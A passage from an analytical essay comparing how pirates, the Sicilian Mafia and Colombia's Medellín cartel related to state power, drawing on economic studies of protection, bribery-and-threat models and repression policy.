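Still, the navy does not deserve all the credit. In *Suppressing piracy in the early eighteenth century*, Wilson (2021) argues that many separate efforts in different colonies contained piracy. This differs from an older view, described by Mewett (2023), that a powerful British state stamped it out in a coordinated campaign. Ogle's squadron fits Wilson's account fairly well, because it sailed after one group of merchants had lobbied for it.

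Rogers's capture of Nassau comes second. It took away the one place where hundreds of pirates could gather, but it mostly changed where they went. They found other havens, such as the Sierra Leone River and Madagascar, which a defender of the haven view could cite in reply. But if any beach where a crew can rest for two weeks counts as a haven, then every surviving crew had one and no evidence could count against the theory.

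### Why they never threatened the empire

The pirates disrupted trade and held a port, but they never came close to taking over a state. In July 1722 they stopped all shipping at Philadelphia for a week. Rediker thinks piracy helps explain why English shipping did not grow between 1715 and 1728. It can be only part of the reason, because the slump began before piracy became widespread. Pirates severely damaged or destroyed only about 11 percent of the captured ships in his sample, and they often released the others after taking food, drink and whatever else they could use.

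The pirates kept the government out of Nassau for about two years. But Nassau had no working government for them to drive out, and they didn't build one that could raise taxes or an army. Rogers met very little resistance when he arrived.

The pirates were limited partly by their small numbers. At their peak there were perhaps 2,000 of them, in crews of about 80 with no common leader, while the navy employed some 13,000 men even in peacetime. The rules that made a crew work well also made it easy to break up. Walter Kennedy, one of the *Buck* mutineers, sailed off with one of Roberts's ships while Roberts was chasing another vessel, and his men decided to go home to Ireland and England with their gold.

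Pirates also lived entirely off other people's trade. The FARC could tax the same coca growers every season, so it had a reason to keep them in business. Pirates had no such arrangement with merchants, who lost money with every robbery and had influence in Parliament. Few pirates seem to have wanted to rule anyone. Most were single men in their twenties who hoped for money, drink and an easier life than the merchant service offered.

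### Hanna's objection: who profited from the havens?

*Pirate Nests and the Rise of the British Empire, 1570-1740* (Hanna 2015) studies piracy from the shore and finds that coastal communities often supported pirates openly. Hanna objects to the haven view because remoteness and weak policing do not explain why a haven lasts. He argues that havens lasted because colonial merchants and governors profited from them.

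In 1653, Dutch shipowners sued the Hull family of New England because Edward Hull had been seizing ships and bringing them to Rhode Island (Hanna 2016). His relative John Hull, the master of the mint, had invested in the voyage but produced letters in which the family tried to restrain Edward. The court acquitted John, and Edward fled to England. In an essay for the National Endowment for the Humanities, Hanna writes that many colonists feared a crackdown on piracy would bring more royal control and courts without juries, so helping a pirate escape from jail was also a political protest.

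Hanna argues that the ports turned against pirates when local merchants gained legal access to trades that monopolies had closed to them, above all the slave trade, because pirates then threatened the merchants' income. This may explain why Nassau lasted only about two years as a haven, while earlier pirates had friendly ports for decades. The pirates at Nassau robbed ships of every nation, including those of the colonial merchants who might otherwise have protected them.

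Greed does not explain every governor's inaction. McDaniel argues in a thesis that some governors lacked the legal power to act against the Nassau pirates because jurisdictions within the empire competed with each other. Wilson thinks Hanna overstates how isolated the later pirates were, since officials in remote places still dealt with them. In 1719 the Portuguese governor of Príncipe, an island off West Africa, let Howell Davis buy provisions even though he suspected Davis was a pirate. They fell out, either because Davis did not pay or because the governor feared punishment for trading with him, and the islanders shot Davis dead.

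## Protection by officials as the cause: the Sicilian Mafia

For more than a century, Sicilian politicians and criminals kept up the kind of deal that the governor of Príncipe briefly struck with Howell Davis. The usual account is that the Sicilian Mafia, whose members call it Cosa Nostra ("our thing"), grew because officials protected it in return for votes, money and the use of its gunmen. On this view, a criminal organization gains power by sharing it with the state and doesn't need to drive the state out. It should also weaken when officials stop protecting it, a prediction that can be tested because Italy turned against the Mafia between 1982 and 1993.

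### A business that sells protection

In *Sicilian Mafia*, the sociologist Gambetta (1993) defines the Mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. This includes protection against being cheated in a trade as well as against theft. Suppose a butcher wants to buy a cow from a farmer he has never met. The cow may be sick, and the butcher may not pay. If the courts take years to settle disputes, both men may prefer to pay someone they fear to make sure neither cheats.

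The protector's income depends on his reputation for violence and on his customers continuing to distrust each other and the courts, so he has no reason to make his customers or the courts more reliable. He can also create the danger himself by burning the crops of a farmer who refuses to pay. An outsider then can't easily tell whether the next farmer who pays is buying a service or giving in to extortion.

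*Private States and the Enforcement of Property Rights*, Bandiera's discussion paper on the Mafia's origins, explains why landowners would buy protection even if it left them worse off as a class. Guards on one estate drive thieves to the neighbour's, so the neighbour must hire guards too. The Mafia therefore earns more where many owners hold small pieces of land. Bandiera adds that the division of the great estates increased the supply of protection by breaking up the feudal lords' private armies.

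A business of this kind can coexist with a government if the police leave it alone. *Mafia in the ballot box* (De Feo and De Luca, 2017) opens with a remark by Paolo Borsellino, a judge who investigated the Mafia, that politicians and mafiosi both get their power from ruling the same places, so they have to fight each other or make a deal. Both sides usually lose less by making a deal, as Mexico's traffickers did under the old ruling party.

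Gambetta's theory also explains why politicians would want the Mafia's help at elections. A politician who buys votes cannot easily check how people voted, and the voters cannot make him keep his promises. A mafioso whom both sides fear can enforce the bargain.

Scalia (2016), in *Crime, Networks and Power*, objects that Gambetta neglects the Mafia's political and social side. Mafiosi also won public office or backed politicians who favoured their businesses and limited repression. The objection seems fair if Gambetta meant his definition to cover everything the Mafia did, but selling protection may still have given it something to offer politicians.

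### What an official weighs

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models what happens when a criminal group can both bribe an official and hurt him. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice Colombian traffickers gave judges.

In the model, an official earns a wage *w*. If he takes part in a corrupt deal, he bears a burden *c*, which includes guilt, the effort of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p* if he refuses. He gets *w + b − c* if he accepts and *w − p* if he refuses, so he accepts whenever *b* is at least *c − p*. Each extra euro's worth of threatened harm therefore reduces the bribe the group has to pay by one euro.

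Some officials cannot go along with the group, because they may be incorruptible or a superior may be watching them. The group then has to carry out its threat, which is costly, so it does not rely on threats alone. Under the model's assumptions, the cost of delivering either a bribe or a punishment rises faster than its size, so the group does best by using both.

In an example with invented numbers, a building inspector earns €40,000 a year, and approving an illegal block of flats would cost him €10,000 in the model's sense. Six inspectors in ten can accept a bribe, and delivering a bribe or punishment worth *x* thousand euros costs the group *x*²/4 thousand euros. The group's cheapest combination is then a bribe of €4,000 and a threat of harm worth €6,000.

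| | Bribes only | Bribes and threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | €10,000 | €4,000 |
| Threatened harm | none | €6,000 |
| Inspector's payoff if he accepts | €40,000 | €34,000 |
| Inspector's payoff if he refuses | €40,000 | €34,000 |
| Smallest favour worth pursuing | €25,000 | €10,000 |

The last row follows from the group's costs. Without threats, the group spends €25,000 to deliver a bribe of €10,000, so bribery is worthwhile only if the permit is worth at least €25,000. With threats, it spends €4,000 on each inspector who accepts and €9,000 on punishing each one who does not, or €6,000 per attempt on average. Six attempts in ten succeed, so each permit costs an average of €10,000 and needs to be worth only that much. Threats therefore make corruption cheaper, and more common because bribery becomes worthwhile for less valuable permits.

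They also change who wants to be an inspector. An engineer who could earn €38,000 in a private firm would take the job if it were worth €40,000 to him, but not if it were worth €34,000. In the model, able people avoid office whether or not they are honest, because honest and corruptible inspectors end up equally badly off. If inspectors could bargain for a larger bribe, however, corruptible ones would do better than honest ones, and honest people would be the first to stay away.

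Threats can work with little violence when officials believe them. In June 2002 the FARC demanded that 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors resign. Two months later, Dal Bó and colleagues report, guerrillas had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned.

*Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) finds that better-paid politicians do more to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that criminals also attack them more often. The simplest version of the model cannot explain this, because the wage appears on both sides of the official's choice and cancels out. The model can explain it if officials who are caught lose their jobs, because a higher wage then raises *c*. If *c* rises from €10,000 to €15,000 in the example, the group offers a bribe of €6,000 and threatens harm worth €9,000. But the study attributes the improvement to changes in how sitting politicians behave, not to better people entering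 politics, so it gives little support to the model's prediction about who seeks office.

### Sulphur, lemons and the drought of 1893

The Mafia's history begins in the 1860s, when the new Italian state took over Sicily from the Bourbon kings and struggled to enforce the law there. Economists have tried to explain why the Mafia took hold in some towns and not others.

Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, compared early reports of Mafia activity with the location of sulphur deposits and found that the Mafia was more common in municipalities with more sulphur. Foreign demand for Sicilian sulphur was rising steeply, and the state did little to protect property. A similar argument has been made about lemons and oranges. The trees need several years of care before they bear fruit, and a vandal can ruin a grove by cutting off its water. In both explanations,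 the Mafia was found where owners had the most to protect. This fits Gambetta's account, but it fits plain extortion nearly as well.

*Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020) argues that a political conflict did more to spread the Mafia than either product. Peasants were joining the Fasci, socialist leagues (unrelated to the later fascists) that demanded higher wages, longer leases and lower taxes on food. A severe drought in the spring of 1893 cut farm output, and the leagues grew rapidly. The government in Rome hesitated to suppress them, so landowners and estate managers turned to the Mafia. Mafiosi had already fired on a peasant rally at Caltavuturo that January before soldiers shot into the crowd, and eleven peasants died.

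The study covers 245 municipalities and uses rainfall in the spring of 1893 to predict where the peasant leagues, or Fasci, organized. It grades the Mafia's strength in each town from zero (no Mafia) to three, based on a map drawn in 1900 by the police inspector Antonino Cutrera. A town with a severe drought was about 35 percentage points more likely to have a league than one with a mild drought, and a league raised the Mafia's grade by about 1.5. By this estimate, the fight against the leagues may account for as much as 38 percent of the Mafia's strength in 1900, while sulphur accounts for 7 percent and citrus for 2 percent.

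Rain in earlier and later years had no comparable effect, so it is less likely that some other feature of dry towns attracted the Mafia. The 38 percent figure is still rough, because Cutrera relied on his own judgement and rainfall predicts the leagues only moderately well once the economists allow for other differences between towns. A direct comparison of towns with and without leagues shows a much weaker link between the leagues and the Mafia, perhaps because the Mafia kept the leagues out of places it already dominated.

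The study also helps with a difficulty for the whole protection theory, which is that politicians may seek out criminal groups that are already strong rather than make them strong. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that the drought had a larger effect where the Mafia was established in the town or nearby. Local demand for its services seems to have been enough. In 1875 Diego Tajani, a former chief prosecutor in Palermo, told parliament that the Mafia was "dangerous and invincible because it is an instrument of local government".

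But the Mafia grew more in response to the peasant leagues where the state had fewer soldiers for policing and slower courts. State weakness and the landowners' protection together helped the Mafia grow, and the landowners might have had less use for it if the state had been stronger.

### Votes for favours

After the Second World War, several Mafia bosses moved their support to the Christian Democrats, the Catholic party that led Italian governments until 1992. The party's main rival was the Communist Party. De Feo and De Luca reason that a governing party will offer more for the Mafia's votes when a national election is close, and that the Mafia will then deliver more of them.

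They followed 12 elections to the lower house across Sicily between 1946 and 1992 and identified 80 Mafia strongholds from a 1987 police report. They measured how close the national contest was by the gap between the two parties in the rest of Italy, which Sicilian mafiosi could hardly influence. The gap shrank by about 17 points between the 1958 and 1983 elections. A simple comparison suggests that this raised the Christian Democratic share of the vote in Mafia towns by about 3.5 points relative to other Sicilian towns. When they used Cutrera's 1900 map to predict where the later strongholds would be, the estimate rose to about 13 points.

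The larger figure implies that the Mafia could move between 60,000 and 102,000 votes in the province of Palermo. Antonino Calderone, a mafioso who became a state witness, estimated 75,000 to 100,000. The similar ranges give the estimate some support, but Calderone may have exaggerated, and the estimate assumes that the old map is related to later elections only through the Mafia's presence.

Politicians can do favours through construction, because they can influence the permits and public contracts it depends on. The same narrowing of the gap raised the share of workers employed in construction in Mafia towns by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with a Sicilian average of 12 percent. This finding is weaker than the one about votes, because it disappears when the economists compare each Mafia town directly with a neighbour. They think this happens because builders from Mafia towns also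 brought work to the next town. Other favours, such as help in court, are harder to count.

Palermo's politics shows the exchange more directly. Salvo Lima and Vito Ciancimino, two Christian Democrats with established Mafia connections, made their careers in the city council in the late 1950s and early 1960s. During what Italians call the "Sack of Palermo", the city issued thousands of building permits that benefited Mafia families. A court later found that Giulio Andreotti, seven times prime minister, had friendly relations with mafiosi until the spring of 1980, but too much time had passed to punish him.

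The Mafia had no fixed loyalty to the Christian Democrats. Between 1958 and 1961 it supported a regional coalition that kept them out of government in Sicily. It also continued to threaten and kill people while it exchanged votes for favours. De Feo and De Luca cite a count of 353 people from outside the Mafia murdered between the end of the war and 1992, 175 of them in the 1980s. The victims included politicians, trade unionists and journalists.

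### The long denial

Many Italian officials denied for decades that the Mafia was an organization. They described "mafia" as an attitude, a Sicilian habit of defending one's honour without involving the police. Cardinal Ernesto Ruffini, the archbishop of Palermo, complained in 1964 that talk of the Mafia slandered Sicily. Some scholars also doubted that there was a single organization. The sociologist Henner Hess described local bosses and their followers who shared methods but had no common command.

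Prosecutors had tried members of a Mafia brotherhood from the mining town of Favara in 1885, and Cutrera had mapped the Mafia town by town. But Hess's view was reasonable given the evidence he had, because members swore secrecy and few witnesses would talk. In 1973 a mafioso named Leonardo Vitale walked into a Palermo police station and described his initiation and his bosses. The courts declared him mentally ill and acquitted most of the men he had accused. Gunmen killed him in 1984, soon after his release.

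The denial protected the Mafia's leaders even when nobody had bribed a judge. If each murder was a separate local crime, prosecutors had to find a witness for each, and a boss who had only given the order was very hard to convict. Two large trials in the late 1960s ended in acquittals or short sentences for most defendants.

### The law, the witness and the maxi-trial

In April 1982 gunmen killed Pio La Torre, a Communist member of parliament who had proposed a law against the Mafia. In September they killed Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, a general whom the government had just sent to Palermo as prefect. Parliament passed La Torre's law within two weeks.

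The new law made it a crime to belong to a mafia-type association, defined as a group that uses intimidation and the silence it produces to commit crimes or take control of businesses. Prosecutors no longer had to connect every member to a particular murder. The law also let the state seize mafiosi's property.

Prosecutors still needed someone to explain how the organization worked. Tommaso Buscetta had been on the losing side of a war among Mafia families, and men working for Salvatore Riina, the boss from Corleone, had killed two of Buscetta's sons. In 1984 Buscetta began talking to Giovanni Falcone, an investigating judge in Palermo. He described an oath, families with ranks, and a commission of bosses that had to approve important murders. If he was right, prosecutors could charge commission members with killings that others had carried out.

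The maxi-trial of more than 400 defendants opened in February 1986 in a fortified courtroom built beside a Palermo prison. By December 1987 the court had sentenced 342 people to a total of 2,665 years in prison and passed 19 life sentences.

The Mafia's leaders had expected their political friends to intervene. According to *The Quiet Payoff* (Carrozzo Magli, Righetto and Schiavone, 2025), the leaders ordered a shift of votes to other parties in the 1987 election to punish the Christian Democrats for not intervening. An appeal court reduced many of the sentences in 1990, but in January 1992 Italy's Supreme Court largely confirmed the original verdict. This made final both the convictions and the courts' acceptance that Cosa Nostra was one organization with a leadership.

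### The murders of 1992 and the bombs of 1993

On 12 March 1992 gunmen shot Salvo Lima near his house outside Palermo. The usual explanation is that Riina held him responsible for the Supreme Court's ruling. On 23 May a bomb under the motorway from Palermo airport killed Falcone, his wife and three bodyguards. On 19 July a car bomb in Palermo killed Borsellino and five of his guards.

*Plata o Plomo?* explains Lima's murder fairly well, since a group that relies on threats has to punish people who fail it. It explains the murders of the judges less well, because its model assumes that a group faces fixed consequences for hurting an official. After the bombings that killed them, the government sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily, Palermo residents protested in the streets, and helping the Mafia became much riskier for politicians.

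The government also extended to Mafia prisoners a regime of strict isolation known as 41-bis, after an article of the prison law. The regime limited their visits, monitored their conversations and kept them apart from most other inmates. Bosses had often run their families from prison, and isolation made this much harder. Police arrested Riina in January 1993. Later that year, Mafia bombs in Florence, Milan and Rome killed ten people and damaged museums and churches. Prosecutors argued that one aim of the bombings was to force the state to relax the prison regime, but the government kept it in place.

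A 1991 law addressed protection at the local level by allowing the national government to dismiss an elected council that criminals have infiltrated and appoint commissioners in its place. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the government did this in 43 Sicilian municipalities between 2001 and 2014. The dismissals are evidence that the government was willing to act, but also that mafiosi still had influence in many town halls twenty years after the murders.

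### Cosa Nostra today

Police arrested Riina's successor, Bernardo Provenzano, in 2006 and Matteo Messina Denaro, the last famous fugitive boss, in January 2023. Messina Denaro died that September. The organization has kept trying to rebuild. In December 2018 police arrested dozens of people after several families met to revive the commission. In February 2025 they arrested more than 180 people in and around Palermo. Prosecutors said the suspects made money from drugs, extortion and gambling, and used encrypted phones, some of them inside prisons.

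By the mid-2020s Cosa Nostra still had local power, but it no longer fought the Italian state or had the national political influence that Lima once gave it. Italians in some neighbourhoods still pay it for protection. By this report's definitions, it can still threaten the state's authority in a town, though it poses little danger to the government in Rome.

Some political protection may also have survived in a less visible form. When a court confiscates a mafioso's villa, the state is supposed to hand it to a public body or a charity. If it doesn't, the family may move back in. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues studied these transfers in Sicily between 1992 and 2022. In Mafia areas, transfers fell sharply after candidates of Forza Italia, Silvio Berlusconi's party, had narrowly come first in a municipality, but narrow victories had no such effect outside those areas.

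The economists interpret the delay as a reward for votes, but they do not document an agreement between any politician and the Mafia. In towns with fewer than 5,000 voters, they find about 30 percent more narrow Forza Italia victories than they would expect. This is a sign that someone was manipulating votes, and it weakens the study's comparison, which depends on close results being largely a matter of luck. The economists therefore also check the larger towns, where manipulation seems to have been less precise.

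### The 'Ndrangheta in the same state

Cosa Nostra declined after 1992, as the protection theory predicts, but another Italian mafia, the 'Ndrangheta, grew under the same laws. The 'Ndrangheta is a group of family-based clans from Calabria, across the strait from Sicily. It made money from kidnapping in the 1970s and 1980s and invested it in drugs. Starting in the 1990s, it became one of Europe's main cocaine traffickers, with branches in northern Italy, Germany, Canada and Australia.

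A defender of the protection theory can reply that national laws do little while local officials keep helping a group. The national government has dismissed more councils for mafia infiltration in Calabria than in Sicily. The state was also slower to recognize the 'Ndrangheta than the Sicilian Mafia. Parliament added the 'Ndrangheta's name to the law on mafia association only in 2010, and Italy's Supreme Court confirmed that it was a single organization in 2016. In 2023, more than thirty-five years after the Palermo trial, a Calabrian court convicted 207 people in a similar trial.

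The 'Ndrangheta killed fewer nationally known officials than Riina's Mafia did and set off no bombs in Florence or Milan, so governments had less reason to concentrate on it. Its clans also recruit heavily among relatives, which made it harder for prosecutors to find a witness like Buscetta, because a member who testifies may have to send his own brothers to prison.

Calabrian officials could protect the clans at home but could offer them little in Germany or Australia, where cocaine money and family ties better explain their growth. Official protection explains more in Sicily, where the Mafia's power depended more on permits, contracts and friendly courts, and where the loss of political protection coincided with mass convictions and the isolation of the bosses. Because all three happened within a few years, it is impossible to tell from Sicily alone how much each contributed to the Mafia's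 decline.

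## Badly designed repression as the cause: the Medellín cartel's war on Colombia

Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel had been at war with the Colombian state for eight years when Riina's men killed Falcone and Borsellino in 1992. Most traffickers avoid such a war because killing a judge brings raids, and they usually do better when the police don't know who they are.

Lessing's *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017) traces the war largely to how the government used force. He calls repression conditional when the state cracks down harder on groups that attack it, and unconditional when it cracks down about as hard whether or not they attack. Under unconditional repression, a trafficker loses little by turning violent.

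### Hide, bribe or fight

Lessing's earlier thesis, *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War* (2012), describes a trafficker's options. He can hide by staying anonymous and running from raids, bribe the people who might arrest him, or fight, often by threatening the same officials he is trying to bribe.

A crackdown makes bribery more expensive, because an officer who can do a trafficker more harm will ask for more money to leave him alone. Threats against the officer push the price back down, as in Dal Bó and colleagues' model.

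A hypothetical trafficker earns $100 million a year before the costs below, which are also invented. If he only hides, raids cost him $40 million a year under ordinary policing and $80 million in a crackdown. The police will call off the raids for a bribe of half of what the raids would cost him. If he threatens the police, they will accept a quarter, but his gunmen cost him $15 million. In the conditional crackdown, the government steps up raids only against traffickers who attack officials.

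| Yearly profit, $ million | Ordinary policing | Unconditional crackdown | Conditional crackdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Bribe quietly | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Bribe and fight | 75 | 65 | 65 |

Under ordinary policing, the trafficker does best by bribing quietly. The unconditional crackdown doubles his bribes, which makes hiring gunmen worthwhile. The conditional crackdown makes quiet bribery the better choice again. The government could get the same result while still raiding everyone, provided that violence cost him at least another $5 million or so.

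But the trafficker earns more under the conditional crackdown than under the unconditional one. *Bribes and bullets* (Lessing 2016) reaches the same result with a fuller model and concludes that no policy can minimize corruption, cartel profits and violence at once. A minister who chooses the conditional policy has to explain why the police are being lenient with known traffickers.

Escobar also wanted to change the law itself, an aim the table leaves out. Lessing calls this violent lobbying and thinks it is rare because political leaders must be undecided enough to give way. Traffickers must also cooperate, even though each benefits from a more favorable law whether or not he helped pay for the bombs.

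### Escobar's way into Congress

Colombia's traffickers learned to cooperate because the M-19, a left-wing guerrilla group, had begun kidnapping them and their relatives for ransom. In November 1981, perhaps as many as 200 traffickers met and agreed to contribute money and gunmen to a joint force called Muerte a Secuestradores ("Death to Kidnappers"), or MAS. MAS worked covertly with army and police units. It captured, tortured and murdered dozens of M-19 members and associates, possibly hundreds, and the M-19 gave up kidnapping traffickers.

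The alliance outlasted the kidnappings. For several years its members divided the American cocaine market peacefully, and Escobar, the most skilled at violence, collected their contributions for protection. Lessing thinks Escobar concluded that fighting was the best answer to extortion. The traffickers of Cali, Colombia's other main cocaine centre, concluded instead that they would gain by doing the state's dirty work and corrupting it from inside.

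Escobar also wanted to be respectable. He built football grounds in Medellín's slums and a whole neighbourhood for people who had been living on the city dump. New Liberalism, a reform movement led by Luis Carlos Galán and Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, expelled him during the 1982 congressional campaign because of his money, but he still won a seat as an alternate.

Lara then became justice minister and began investigating drug money. Escobar arranged for an ally to produce evidence in Congress that Lara had taken a trafficker's donation. Lara responded by publicly calling Escobar a trafficker, and by October 1983 he had forced Escobar out of Congress. In March 1984 the police seized 14 tonnes of cocaine at Tranquilandia, a processing complex in the jungle. It was the world's largest cocaine seizure up to then. On 30 April Escobar's gunmen killed Lara.

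### The fight over extradition

President Belisario Betancur had opposed extraditing Colombians to the United States, but at Lara's funeral he announced that he would allow it. Traffickers feared extradition more than a trial at home because American judges were much harder to bribe or threaten. Escobar and his allies campaigned against it as "Los Extraditables". Their motto was that they preferred a tomb in Colombia to a jail in the United States.

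Colombia's extradition law stayed unsettled for years. The Supreme Court struck down the extradition treaty with the United States on procedural grounds, but presidents extradited some suspects under emergency powers. Traffickers could therefore reasonably believe that another bombing might end extradition.

Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* reports that 35 members of the M-19 seized Bogotá's Palace of Justice, the seat of the Supreme Court, on 6 November 1985. The army retook the building in a 27-hour operation. About 100 people died, including Supreme Court judges, according to *Rodríguez Vera y otros (Palacio de Justicia)*, a case summary by the human rights organization CEJIL.

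People still dispute the cartel's part in the siege. Some of Escobar's associates later claimed that he paid for it to stop the court from approving extradition and to destroy case files, but former M-19 leaders have denied this. The two groups had made peace after the kidnappings, so a deal was possible. But the M-19's own quarrel with Betancur already gave it a reason to attack.

From 1987 the government concentrated on Medellín and largely left Cali alone. Galán, who favoured extradition, became the front-runner for the 1990 presidential election, and in August 1989 Escobar had him killed at a campaign rally. President Virgilio Barco declared war on the cartel and resumed extraditions by decree. In November a bomb destroyed an Avianca airliner and killed 110 people. The bomb's target was César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as candidate but was not on board. In December a truck bomb at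 the headquarters of the DAS, the Colombian intelligence agency, killed more than 50 people.

By this point the cartel met this report's definition of a threat to the state. It did not want to govern, but Escobar had prevented a candidate from becoming president.

### Surrender, escape and death

Gaviria won the election. The cartel had declared a truce shortly before he took office, and he offered traffickers lighter treatment if they turned themselves in. Escobar improved his bargaining position by kidnapping prominent journalists, including a former president's daughter. The government said publicly that there was nothing to negotiate, but it negotiated for almost nine months over Escobar's confession, his protection from extradition and his prison.

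In June 1991 the assembly writing Colombia's new constitution banned extradition. Escobar surrendered the same day and moved into a prison above Medellín that he had built to his wishes and staffed with his own people. He ran his business from there for about a year. Then he had two of his associates murdered, and in July 1992 the government tried to move him to an ordinary prison. He escaped easily. The US Embassy said the transfer was the right decision but was carried out with "unbelievable incompetence", and it blamed corruption above all.

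A special police unit, the Search Bloc, hunted Escobar with American help. So did Los Pepes ("People Persecuted by Pablo Escobar"), a secret vigilante group of Cali traffickers, former associates and other enemies. Los Pepes attacked his relatives, his property and the people who worked for him. According to the US Embassy, security forces killed two of his chief lieutenants in March 1993 and Los Pepes killed two more.

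The police were in contact with the vigilantes. According to American intelligence sources in declassified cables published by the National Security Archive (2008), a research group in Washington, the head of the national police had told an officer to keep in touch with Fidel Castaño, the leader of Los Pepes, officially to collect intelligence. A few days later President Gaviria ordered the contact to stop and had a police commander tell Los Pepes to disband. This suggested to the American embassy that he knew the commander could reach them. It is still unclear how much American intelligence reached the vigilantes.

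On 2 December 1993 the Search Bloc found Escobar in a house in Medellín and shot him dead.

Lessing holds Escobar responsible for the deaths of some 30 judges, more than 400 police officers, a governor and an attorney general. There is no comparable figure for civilians. The bombings of the airliner and the DAS building and a January 1993 bombing in Bogotá killed more than 180 people, most of them civilians, and Escobar's men bombed hundreds of other targets. A full count would also have to separate his victims from those killed by guerrillas, paramilitaries and rival traffickers in the same years.

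### Cali's quieter way

Lessing quotes the Cali cartel as describing its policy with the words "We don't kill judges, we buy them." Cali's leaders behaved like respectable businessmen and, when a bribe failed, relied on flight and anonymity. They could be violent, as their part in Los Pepes shows, but seldom toward the state.

The state's concentration on Medellín encouraged the Cali cartel to attack its rival in 1988 and later to help the police against Escobar. Cali dominated the drug trade after his death. According to Lessing, its leaders gave large sums to Ernesto Samper's presidential campaign in 1994 and got a promise of amnesty in return. Once the payments became public, Samper could no longer risk protecting them, and in 1995 the police captured the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers, who led the cartel. Colombia extradited them in the following decade, after lifting its constitutional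 ban.

Cali's fall does not fit Lessing's theory well. The government cracked down on the cartel even though it had not fought the state. Cali therefore no longer had a reward for staying quiet, yet it did not start a war. Its leaders may have expected short sentences in Colombian prisons, or Escobar's death may have deterred them.

### Does the timing fit?

The best evidence for Lessing's argument comes from 1990 to 1993. The cartel reduced its attacks on the state once the government promised leniency in return under its surrender policy, and Escobar resumed them after the government withdrew the offer. But Escobar also gained a ban on extradition and a comfortable prison during this period, so he may have stopped because he had got what he wanted.

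The early years are harder to classify. In his thesis, Lessing found it fairly clear that the first crackdown was at least partly conditional, because Lara's murder brought a much harsher response. His book calls the repression of 1983 to 1986 unconditional. Either label can be defended, the first by the response in the days after the murder and the second by a campaign that threatened all traffickers with extradition. But the theory is hard to test if an analyst can choose the label after seeing how much violence followed.

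The thesis also suggests that the state rewarded violence. Betancur was offering generous peace terms to guerrillas whom the army had recently tried to destroy. Escobar could conclude that a group would get an amnesty if it fought long enough but a trial if it gave up early. Lessing calls this inverse conditionality. It explains Escobar's persistence better than the payoff table does, because he kept escalating after 1989 even though the government was hitting him harder than it hit anyone else.

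Rafael Pardo, who was defence minister during the hunt for Escobar, disputes the importance of extradition because much of the violence came between 1986 and 1989, when extradition was not in force, and because governments imposed it in response to murders. Lessing replies that Escobar killed Galán because Galán promised to bring extradition back. Escobar also had reasons to kill police officers and judges that did not depend on extradition. He had been bribing and threatening judges since his arrest in 1976, and he later had the arresting officers murdered.

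### Escobar's ambition

Policy alone cannot explain why Medellín fought the state and Cali did not. In 1984 both cartels faced the same president, police and extradition treaty, and the government had not yet begun to treat them differently. Escobar wanted public recognition, but Galán had expelled him from his political movement and Lara had humiliated him in front of the country. A more cautious man might have left politics and, like Cali's leaders, gone on shipping cocaine.

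Lessing partly agrees. He calls Colombia's drug war unusual because one man played such a large part in it, and he accepts that Escobar's desire for respect may have clouded his judgement. But Escobar tried other methods before he attacked the government. He ran for office, offered Lara money and tried to ruin Lara's reputation. When none of this worked, he had Lara killed.

Ambition also does not explain the pauses in the war. Escobar was just as ambitious in the second half of 1991 as in 1989, but he had much less to gain from bombing Bogotá. His character probably explains why the war began with the Medellín cartel, but the government's changing offers do more to explain when he fought and when he stopped. Traffickers with other temperaments have also fought states, so a theory based on Escobar's vanity would explain little outside Colombia.

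### Medellín after Escobar

Escobar's death did not reduce the supply of cocaine. The United Nations estimates that Colombia could produce several times as much in 2000 as in 1993, partly because coca growing had moved there from Peru and Bolivia. Smaller trafficking groups replaced the two cartels, and the FARC and the paramilitaries took a larger share of the business. Fidel Castaño's brother Carlos united many of the paramilitaries in a national federation, the AUC, so the hunt for Escobar had strengthened some of the people who caused the state's next crisis. But open war between cartels and the state ended. Lessing conjectures that the authorities have since deterred it by cracking down hardest on traffickers who attack them.

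Medellín still has about 350 neighbourhood gangs, known as *combos*. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses for *Gang rule* (2024). Many combos break up fights, punish thieves and collect debts. Households that pay a regular security fee typically pay about $1 a week, and businesses about $2. The combos earn much more from selling drugs, which became their main business in the early 2000s.

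The usual explanation for gang rule is that gangs step in where the state is weak, which implies that more policing should push them out. Blattman and colleagues tested this using new districts that Medellín drew in 1987. Each district had its own police station and offices for settling disputes, so some blocks ended up closer to these services than otherwise similar blocks across the new border. Over the next decades, the number of police per resident almost tripled.

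In 2019, residents of blocks that new borders had placed 400 metres closer to the state reported 23 percent more gang rule. The increase seems to have come mainly from neighbourhoods near profitable drug markets, with no sign of it where drug profits were low. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed at the new borders, and the economists found no sign that anything did.

Gang leaders explained that they keep order so that the police have no reason to come. They are especially careful to avoid murders, which bring in specialized units from outside the neighbourhood that are hard to bribe or frighten. The survey does not support the leaders' other claim, that good rule makes residents loyal. In the profitable drug areas, residents thought less of the gangs where the state was closer, even though the gangs governed more there.

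The leaders' first explanation is close to Lessing's idea on a smaller scale. Disorder brings the police, so the combos suppress it by governing. Police can therefore deter violence and still leave a criminal organization in charge of the street. In 31 percent of the neighbourhoods surveyed, residents said the combo responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did. Fewer than half of the people asked thought their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo.

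## Crackdown, fragmentation and recruitment: Mexico's cartels since 2006

Mexico's traffickers once had a reason to avoid bloodshed, as Medellín's combos do today. Under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which dominated the country for most of the twentieth century, restraint was one of the conditions for being left alone. By the late 2000s this restraint had gone. Murders rose from fewer than 9,000 in 2007 to nearly 36,000 in 2021, according to *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023).

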